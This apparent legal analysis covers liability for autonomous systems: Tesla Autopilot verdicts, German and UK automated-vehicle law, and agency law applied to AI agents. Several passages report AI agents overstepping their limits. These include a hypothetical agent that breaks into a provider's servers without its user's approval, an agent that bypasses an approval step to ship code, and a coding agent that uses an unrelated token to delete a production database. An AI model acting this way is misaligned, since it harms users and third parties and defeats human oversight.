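The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages in most cases. The cap is $387 million, well above the award, if it is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but about $127.7 million if it is based only on Tesla's share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to use Tesla's share if it does not throw the award out, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensatory damages in this case.

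| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

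Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial (Electrek, 2026). That looks like an expensive mistake now, but it would prove a good decision if the appeal removed the punitive damages. The court could also order a new trial. Tesla asked Bloom for one, arguing that the jury had heard several theories of defect and that the verdict could not stand if any of them was legally insufficient. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

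### Trials that Tesla won and cases it settled

One verdict is weak evidence of what juries generally do, and Tesla had won both earlier Autopilot trials in California. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. In October 2023, a Riverside County jury found no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 that had left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring his two passengers. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking.

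The Riverside claimants said the car itself had steered off the road. The victims in Florida had an easier case because they did not need to show a malfunction. They could accept that Autopilot had worked as Tesla intended and argue that Tesla should have expected people to misuse it. A claimant whose AI agent did what its design allowed would be in a similar position.

Most other cases have ended in confidential settlements, which assign no percentages of fault. In 2024, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in California in 2018 when his car hit a highway barrier. In June 2026, it settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in Arizona in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a more capable Level 2 system, killed a pedestrian (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*; Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit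 Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash had prompted a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, 2026).

In September 2026, Tesla also settled a case that would have tested its marketing before a jury (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour with Autopilot on. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), says that in May 2025 the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let the family pursue a fraud claim based partly on Musk's statements. The family could make stronger use of the marketing than the Florida plaintiffs, who were bystanders and had not relied on anything Tesla said. The report calls the Florida verdict the only exception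 to Tesla's practice of settling fatal cases shortly before trial. That overlooks Riverside, but it suggests that no other fatal case had reached a verdict in 2026 by early September.

In a newer Texas case, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman, and her family sued both the company and the driver, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. Federal investigators then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as reported in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That resembles McGee's conduct, though McGee never pressed the pedal by more than 20%. If the case reaches a jury, the driver can argue for himself that Tesla should bear part of the loss.

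### Criminal cases against the human alone

Criminal courts cannot divide guilt into percentages, and in the best-known American cases prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car and cut the number of employees in each vehicle from two to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing one. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and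 a county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged him but not Tesla. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

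The companies may still have been at fault despite these outcomes. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it is easier to show what one driver did in the last few seconds than to prove criminal negligence in a series of decisions by engineers and managers. A civil jury that hears evidence about both can still assign the company a share of the fault.

### Laws that settle control in advance

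The Florida jury divided responsibility more than six years after the crash, whereas Germany and the UK have passed laws that settle much of the question in advance.

In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for deaths, injuries and damage caused by its operation, with narrow exceptions such as force majeure. The keeper is the person who has the use of the car and pays for it, usually the owner. Insurance is compulsory, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. In a crash like McGee's, the victims could claim without proving anything about Autopilot, and the insurer could then try to recover money from the manufacturer.

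Germany's parliament added rules for more automated cars in 2017. Under section 1b, a driver who has switched on a Level 3 or similar function may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to retake control without delay. The driver must do so when the car signals for it, or when the driver should realise from obvious circumstances that the function is no longer suitable. The car must record when control passes between driver and system, so a court can check which was in control. The cap on strict liability for deaths and injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million when an automated function caused the harm. Amendments from 2021 permit Level 4 vehicles, which need no driver, in approved areas under the supervision of a person who can switch them off remotely. All of these rules are in force. The German regulator approved the first Level 3 system, from Mercedes-Benz, in December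 2021.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility further away from the human. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it so they can step in immediately. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, then answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light by itself. They must still respond when the car asks them to take over, and become responsible again once the time allowed for this runs out. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

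The user's immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when a self-driving car causes an accident. The insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insured person can also recover compensation, unless the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. An American driver who was 51% at fault might recover nothing.

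The British system is not yet fully in operation because most of the 2024 Act, which became law in May of that year, depends on detailed regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to complete these regulations in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

Neither country relieves a Level 2 driver of the duty to watch. The British test is useful because it ties the company's responsibility to whether the human can safely stop paying attention, so a company that sells drivers the freedom to look away cannot then blame them for doing so. British law also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to convince drivers it can drive itself when it has not been authorised to do so.

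### What carries over to AI agents

Marketing is one of three features of the Florida case that apply readily to software agents, because it affects how closely a reasonable person will supervise. If Company Y advertised an assistant that handles everything while its customers sleep, but its terms of use said that they must watch it, a jury would see both statements. However, McGee's testimony shows that a claimant may need evidence that the user saw the advertising or at least shared the belief it encouraged.

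The comparison also applies to limits on use. Tesla warned drivers in its manual to stay off roads like Card Sound Road, but its software did not stop them from ignoring the warning. Y's terms forbid illegal tasks, but the agent could still attack Z's servers. Both companies identified a limit and relied on someone else to follow it. The obvious equivalent of geofencing is software that limits which systems an agent may enter, although acceptable websites are harder to list than suitable roads.

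The third is monitoring of the human. A user can click "approve" without paying attention, just as a driver can keep a hand on the steering wheel without watching the road. Y's records might reveal that a customer approves every request within a second, as Tesla's data revealed 23 strikeouts. A company that collects such evidence and doesn't act on it will find it hard to argue that it didn't expect careless supervision.

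The driver's share is a poorer guide to the user's. McGee was pressing the accelerator and could have seen the road by looking up. Alice was asleep and never received the approval request she had asked for. She did nothing comparable to speeding through a stop sign, so a 67% share would be hard to justify. A user who saw a warning and told the agent to carry on would be much more like McGee.

A car also has one driver at a time and usually one manufacturer that answers for the whole product, whereas an agent may combine a developer's model, a deployer's instructions and a third party's tools. A jury would then have to divide the companies' share of fault among them. Driving is a narrow task with detailed traffic laws and decades of safety tests, which let Tesla compare its car with more than 70 others. No equivalent set of rules covers every task a general-purpose agent may do. Developers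 may also change the model after the user has signed up, making it less clear which version the court should compare with the state of the art.

Whether a claim succeeds also depends on the type of loss. Benavides's family and Angulo sued over a death and physical injuries, which tort law compensates most readily. An AI agent is more likely to lose money or expose data, and many American courts restrict negligence and product claims for purely financial loss. Z's claim against a developer might therefore fail even if a jury would have assigned the developer a third of the fault.

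Most American states also require drivers to insure against injuring other people, although Florida generally does not, and the German and British systems rely on an insurer to pay first. But no general rule requires the user of an AI agent to have insurance. If a jury in a state with several liability assigned Alice 67% of Z's $1,000,000 loss, Z would have a judgment for $670,000 against Alice, who has $50,000.

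## When does the law treat an agent's act as someone else's act?

When a jury divides fault, it compares what each defendant did wrong. But a court can also hold a defendant responsible for something another person did, as when a delivery company pays for its driver's crash. Lawyers call this attribution. It would make Z's claim over the break-in much easier, because if the break-in counted as the act of Alice, Company Y or the developer, Z would not have to find an earlier mistake in how that party trained, built or supervised the agent.

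In the United States, many of the rules on attribution come from agency law, which the American Law Institute summarised in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). These rules do not apply directly to software, which is not a legal person, but scholars use them as a model because they developed over centuries of disputes about who is responsible for delegated work.

### What did the principal authorise?

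Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agent is subject to the control of the person it acts for, called the principal. That control need not be complete. In a comment that Kolt cites, the drafters noted that no agent is an automaton that carries out commands mindlessly but perfectly. They meant to contrast people with machines, but today's AI agents don't carry out commands perfectly either.

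A principal is liable for wrongs that fall within the agent's actual authority. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This authority includes steps necessary or incidental to the principal's goal. The agent must interpret its instructions reasonably and sometimes must ask for clarification.

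Alice gave no actual authority for the break-in. Nobody could reasonably read a request for a place in a class as permission to attack a cloud provider, and the agent itself classed the break-in, in its written reasoning, as a step that needed her approval. Authority is harder to determine when instructions are vaguer. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Because the agent must choose the products, customers and sales methods, this user would find it harder to argue that an aggressive method was unauthorised.

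A principal can also become responsible for an act afterwards by ratifying it, for example by keeping its benefits while knowing how the agent obtained them. If the agent told Alice in the morning how it had got her a place in the class, and she went anyway, Z could argue that she had ratified the break-in.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's own conduct. Suppose a shop privately forbids a salesman to offer discounts, but lets him serve customers and operate the till. A customer who accepts a discount can hold the shop to it. If Alice's agent used her login and card to book a hotel room she didn't want, the hotel could make a similar argument. Z could not make that argument, because it never dealt with the agent or believed Alice had approved the break-in. Apparent authority therefore matters mostly for unwanted contracts and false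 statements. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that a federal law from 2000 also recognises contracts made through "electronic agents", but only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

### Who has the right of control?

Principals have much wider liability for employees than for independent contractors. An employer is often vicariously liable even for acts it had forbidden. A family that hires a removal firm is generally not liable if the firm's van hits somebody, with exceptions such as especially dangerous work. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, a worker is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work, so an employer that never visits its warehouse is still responsible for the people who work there.

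Courts decide who is an employee by weighing several facts, many of them listed in section 220 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958). The table applies the main ones to Alice's assistant.

| Factor | Suggests employment if | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control over details | The hirer may direct how the work is done | Alice sets the task and some limits, Y can change the instructions and permissions, and the developer shapes the model's behaviour in training |
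| Tools and workplace | The hirer supplies them | Y supplies the software, and Alice supplies her data |
| Skill | The work needs little special skill | Booking a class needs little, but breaking into a server needs a lot |
| Duration | The relationship is long | Alice assigns short jobs, while Y runs the service continuously |
| Payment | The hirer pays by time, not by the job | Nobody pays the agent |
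| Regular business | The work is part of the hirer's business | Running errands is Y's business, but a private matter for Alice |

Company Y looks most like an employer, because it wrote the standing instructions, can change them at any time and sells the agent's work as its product. Alice is more like somebody who books a cleaner through a company and says which rooms to clean. A business that uses another company's agent in its own operations would look much more like an employer than she does, because it controls what the agent can access and how it is monitored.

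The developer is harder to classify. It strongly influences how the agent works, but mostly before anyone assigns a task. A medical school also shapes how doctors behave, and nobody treats it as their employer. However, a medical school cannot retrain all its graduates overnight or stop them working, whereas a developer can update the model or cut Y off, unless it has released the model for download.

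A user's right to control an agent is a poor measure of what the user can do. Courts accept an employer's unused right of control as sufficient because the employer chose not to use it and could have hired a manager. Alice was nominally supervising the agent and had the right to refuse the break-in, but the agent never asked her, so she had no practical way to exercise that right that night.

### Errands of the agent's own

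An employer is not responsible for everything an employee does during working hours. In the classic English case, *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, and there was evidence that he had gone out of his way to visit a friend. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he had gone on a "frolic of his own". The jury found the master liable.

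Under section 7.07, an employee's act falls outside the job if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. By this test, Alice's agent acted within the job, because it broke into Z's servers to get her the place she wanted, much as a driver might speed to make a delivery on time. Disobeying instructions does not by itself take an act outside the job. *Acting with AI* (2026) analyzes departures from instructions using the law on people who pursue a common plan.

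The test works less well if the agent does something that benefits no one, such as deleting a stranger's files. A court would then have to decide what the software intended. The agent's written reasoning might help, but Kolt warns that it may not accurately reflect how the agent operates. He also notes that there is only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, which is the usual reason human agents betray their principals.

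Some American courts avoid the question of intent by asking whether the act was a characteristic risk of the employer's activity. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened valves on the dry dock where it was under repair, and part of the dock flooded. He was not trying to help the Coast Guard, but the federal appeals court in New York held the government liable because crew members going to and from the ship might foreseeably damage the dock. This approach would suit AI agents better than a test of intent, since a company that offers agents to thousands of customers can expect some of the agents to misbehave, even if it can't predict how.

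### If control falls, does liability fall?

Kolt quotes another scholar, Oliver, who argues that the usual rule creates a bad incentive. If a principal's liability depends on its degree of control, the principal is less likely to be liable when the agent is more autonomous. People who operate AI programs could therefore avoid liability by not controlling them.

Suppose two companies use agents to pay their suppliers. One has an employee check every payment, and the other lets the agent pay whatever it likes. If both agents send a customer's money to a fraudster, the first company looks like an employer that directed the work in detail, and the second looks like a client that left the details to a contractor. The second company has saved the cost of checking and also reduced its liability. Kolt expects companies throughout the supply chain to point to the agent's autonomy in the same way.

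The objection is strong against a test of actual control but weaker against a test based on the right of control, which the second company still has. A separate rule of agency law, section 7.05, makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Under that rule, the company's decision not to check anything counts against it. But the victim has to prove carelessness and foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the foreseeability requirement suits such unpredictable agents.

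Another reason not to treat an AI agent as an independent contractor is that a contractor, such as a removal firm, is a separate person or business that the victim of its carelessness can still sue. If a court released the user and the deployer because the agent worked independently, the victim would have nobody left to sue except perhaps the developer. Courts can therefore apply the rules about employees to AI agents by analogy, without the exemption for people who hire contractors.

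Kolt proposes asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. A court would look at each party's access to information, such as the results of safety tests, its ability to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. In the break-in, nearly all of these factors point to Company Y and the developer. A company that could easily have checked its agent's payments is responsible whether or not it did, so the test removes the reward for not checking. However, unlike ordinary fault rules, the test also counts wealth against a defendant, so a rich developer could end up paying for a careless deployer.

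### The agent as an instrument

Another answer to the objection is to treat the software as an instrument of whoever uses it, which requires no agency relationship. What the software does is then the user's own act, just as a person who breaks a window with a hammer has broken the window. Several courts and tribunals have taken this approach when a company's own software made a mistake in dealing with a customer.

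In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a man let his car insurance lapse, had an accident and then paid his premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident, and State Farm argued that the computer's mistake should not bind it. A federal appeals court held that State Farm was bound. It reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that people give it, so the mistake was made by State Farm's staff, who knew about the accident.

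In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Another page of the website ruled out refunds for completed trips, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. In June 2026, a German court likewise attributed AI search summaries to Google.

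These decisions make it hard for a business to blame its own software, but they help Z less. A small claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt was a customer, to whom the airline owed a duty of care, and he still had to show that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The reasoning in *Bockhorst* fits a trained model badly, since nobody directed Alice's agent to break into anything. In each dispute, a single company used the software in its own business, so nobody had to choose between a user, a deployer and a developer.

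According to a review of Kolt's work in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the line between a tool and an actor is fine and needs to be drawn carefully, because crossing it is supposed to trigger a different legal regime.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Some claims depend on what a party knew, which is hard to decide when software did everything. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault in its systems cut off market prices, and its software began selling off customers' positions. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its own software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin when market data ran out. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

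Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which required B2C2 to have known of the other side's mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Four of the five judges held that the court should look at the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and had no minds of their own. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade at such prices by mistake, so the contracts stood.

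Lord Mance dissented. He thought it unrealistic to apply rules about human traders to computers without adapting them, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Lord Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority's method would often find no relevant knowledge when an AI agent acts. The developer's engineers did not write a rule about Z's servers, Company Y did not foresee the outage, and Alice was asleep. Only the agent had any information about the break-in, and a court that looks only at human minds would not count that information as anyone's knowledge.

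Lord Mance's approach is close to a proposal by the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because an AI agent has no intentions, courts should either ascribe intentions to it or judge its behaviour by an objective standard, and then hold the people behind it responsible. Kolt reports that they also think using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. For the break-in, the court would ask whether a reasonable human assistant would have entered Z's servers. The answer is plainly no, and it does not depend on what anyone knew at midnight.

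The proposal deals well with the objection about control, since an unsupervised agent has to meet the same standard as a supervised one. It is less clear what that standard should be when no human does a comparable job. Under agency law, an agent must act with the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and with more if it has special skills. Kolt worries that if specialised medical or legal agents had to meet a higher standard than general ones, wealthy developers might avoid building them and leave the work to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety. An objective standard also doesn't identify the responsible person, because Alice, Y and the developer are all behind the agent in some sense.

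### When more autonomy means more liability

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a claimant has used agency law against the company that supplied the hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he received only rejections, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In 2023, he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

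Federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and their agents. Workday, sued under these laws, argued that it was merely a software vendor. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the federal agency enforcing these laws had supported that theory. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

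The agent here is Workday, a legal person, so the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The software's autonomy still mattered. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates, and that this finding relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by an employer's own criteria would not have made its maker an agent.

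This reverses the incentive that troubles Kolt, because a supplier becomes more exposed to liability as its product takes over more of the customer's judgement, which is also what makes the product valuable. If courts carried the idea over to tort law, Company Y could not easily argue that it had only supplied a tool when its agent had chosen how to carry out the errand. The employers can also be liable, since anti-discrimination law applies to them directly.

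Lin decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue, and no court has found that Workday discriminated. The statutes in that case also mention agents expressly, whereas Z would have to rely on general tort law. In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a nationwide group, in a case involving about 1.1 billion applications. On 22 June 2026, she also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening tools from that state, but she granted other parts of Workday's motion to dismiss (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

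### An agent that uses a customer's login

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to Alice's situation, because a consumer sends an agent to someone else's website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which analyze them and return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its AI products could not use the store, and that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

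Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

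The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It treated the assistant, however advanced, as a tool, so the court had to decide which person had used it to access Amazon's computers. It decided that the user had, because Perplexity's servers had never communicated with Amazon's. The same court had earlier held a company liable in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but in that case it had assumed without much discussion that the company itself had accessed the site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

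The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. It said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still restrict access through its contracts with customers.

The reasoning could leave users exposed to lawsuits. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He also expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to help, and to treat the provider as the one who acted once its help passes some undefined point. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the decision made it profoundly uncertain when the operator of an AI agent is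 responsible for what the agent does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit refused the rehearing on 10 September, and the case went back to the trial court (Everything-PR, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. At about the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. That wording puts both the customer and the company that built the agent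 in breach.

If Alice's assistant worked like Comet, the same reasoning would make her the person who entered Z's servers. But the hacking law covers only intentional access, and she intended to book a class, so perhaps nobody broke it. If the agent ran on Company Y's own computers and contacted Z from there, a court could find that Y had entered. It is reasonable to interpret "access" by where the software runs, but that is a bad way to decide who pays Z, because Y could move the last step to its customers' laptops without making the agent any safer.

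### One act, several principals

Courts have long had to decide which employer is responsible when one lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority in Liverpool hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that was loading a ship. The driver carelessly injured a man. The contract described the driver as the firm's servant, but the House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still the responsible employer because the firm could tell him which cargo to move, but not how to work the crane.

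Alice told the agent what to get, and Company Y and the developer determined how it would get it. On this reasoning, Y's clause making her responsible for the agent would not settle who is liable to Z. A user who directed the method, for example by telling the agent to get past a login page, would be in a very different position. For lent employees, the American Restatement similarly focuses on which employer was better placed to prevent the injury.

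A court can sometimes hold more than one principal liable for the same act. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through a duct in a factory and broke a sprinkler pipe, causing a flood. One firm had supplied him and another supervised him on site, and both had been entitled to stop him. England's Court of Appeal held both of them vicariously liable. Neither firm was itself at fault, so the court had no fault to compare and divided the loss equally.

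Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think that AI makes this kind of inquiry unworkable because human and software contributions are too entangled to separate. In tort cases, they would replace it with strict or no-fault liability for businesses. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the wider assumption that existing rules fail because AI is unpredictable. A court can hold Y responsible for its agent without tracing each decision to a human or a machine, so the inquiry needs less precision than Mukherjee and Chang suppose. Their objection is stronger when the court has to divide the loss among several principals.

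American rules on shared fault do not fill this gap. If a human driver is 40% at fault for a crash, the employer pays the driver's 40%, and the jury doesn't have to judge the employer's own conduct. A jury cannot assign a share of fault to an AI agent, so it has to divide the fault directly among the people and companies behind it. Suppose a court attributes the break-in to Company Y and the developer but not to Alice. If it divided Z's $1,000,000 loss equally, as in *Viasystems*, each company would bear $500,000. If it divided the loss by each company's own fault, using the earlier ratio of 50 to 30, Y would bear $625,000 and the developer $375,000.

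## How much supervision can the law expect of a user?

If a court divides Z's loss by fault, Alice's share depends on how closely a reasonable person in her position would have supervised the agent. She might have prevented the break-in by staying up and watching the screen, but she was careless not to do so only if a reasonable user would have done it.

Agents make this standard hard to set because they act faster, for longer and in more places than one person can follow. A coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an agent tried to shut down programs on about 2,000 units of a computing system, but an automated check stopped it, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started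 an agent at 10 p.m. and let it work until 5 a.m.

### The reasonable non-technical user

For an agent like Alice's, which handles many kinds of task and which Company Y sells to the general public, IMDA's group discussed a standard based on what a "reasonable non-technical user" would be likely to do. The group thought sorting users into many skill levels would be unwieldy, but noted that courts can still adjust a standard to the person, as they do when they distinguish executive from non-executive company directors.

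Alice did fairly well by this standard. The group named two precautions that a court might expect of her, and she took the first by adding her own safeguards to the prompt. Even if her wording had been poor, it might not have caused the loss. The agent's written reasoning, if it is an accurate record, suggests that the agent understood her instruction and went ahead anyway, so it would probably have ignored a better one too.

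The group had doubts about the second precaution, monitoring the agent for unsafe acts. A general-purpose agent may do something unexpected at any moment, so a user with a duty to catch every such act would have to watch it constantly. That burden grows with each task the user hands over. It would also defeat the purpose of the product, since few people would want an agent to make midnight bookings if they had to stay up to watch it.

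### Expertise, permissions and the chance to intervene

A standard of supervision set for ordinary consumers does not suit a software engineer. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that a user's accountability should grow with their capacity to make an informed decision about using the system. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate can decide when to rely on it, but a passenger in a self-driving car has no comparable way to judge its software.

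The permissions a user grants also matter because the user decides on them in advance, with time to think, and needs no special alertness to do it well. Somebody who gives an agent access to one calendar can reasonably supervise it less than somebody who gives it the company's bank login. Alice had given hers a link to a single document, and the credit card in it had a payment limit, so the break-in did not depend on her granting access carelessly.

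The user must also have had a real opportunity to stop the harm. IMDA's group heard about an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and put the change into the live product. It would be unreasonable to call him careless for not responding.

Herbosch mentions an American rule for weighing precautions, the Learned Hand test, under which a party is careless only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that checking a deletion takes a user a minute, worth $1, and that one deletion in 10,000 would destroy data worth $100,000. The expected loss per deletion is $10, so a check that always catches the mistake is worth making. If opening a file carries a one in ten million risk of the same loss, the expected loss is one cent,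 and a reasonable user would skip the check. The test therefore supports a duty to check a few dangerous steps and counts against a duty to check everything. This reasoning also assumes that the user will notice the problem when they look.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS was the user. The agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was stored with Railway, a cloud host.

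The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the software when some login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. The deletion required a token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deletions. One command erased the live database and the backups kept on the same volume in nine seconds.

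The newest copy Crane could recover himself was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Railway then restored the data from separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane.

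| Party | What it controlled | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | The choice of token, where it kept the token, and its own copies of the data | A token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup held elsewhere |
| Cursor, the deployer | The agent's standing instructions and the software checks on its commands | An effective block on destructive commands that nobody had requested |
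| Anthropic, the developer | How the model learned to treat instructions and irreversible steps | A model that reliably stopped to ask |
| Railway, the cloud host | What each token allowed and how deletion worked | A confirmation step or delay, and clear labels on tokens |

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that nothing had warned him. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that there were narrower tokens, limited to particular projects or environments, though he admitted that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Even a narrow token might have been able to delete the live service's data if Crane needed it to manage that service's domains.

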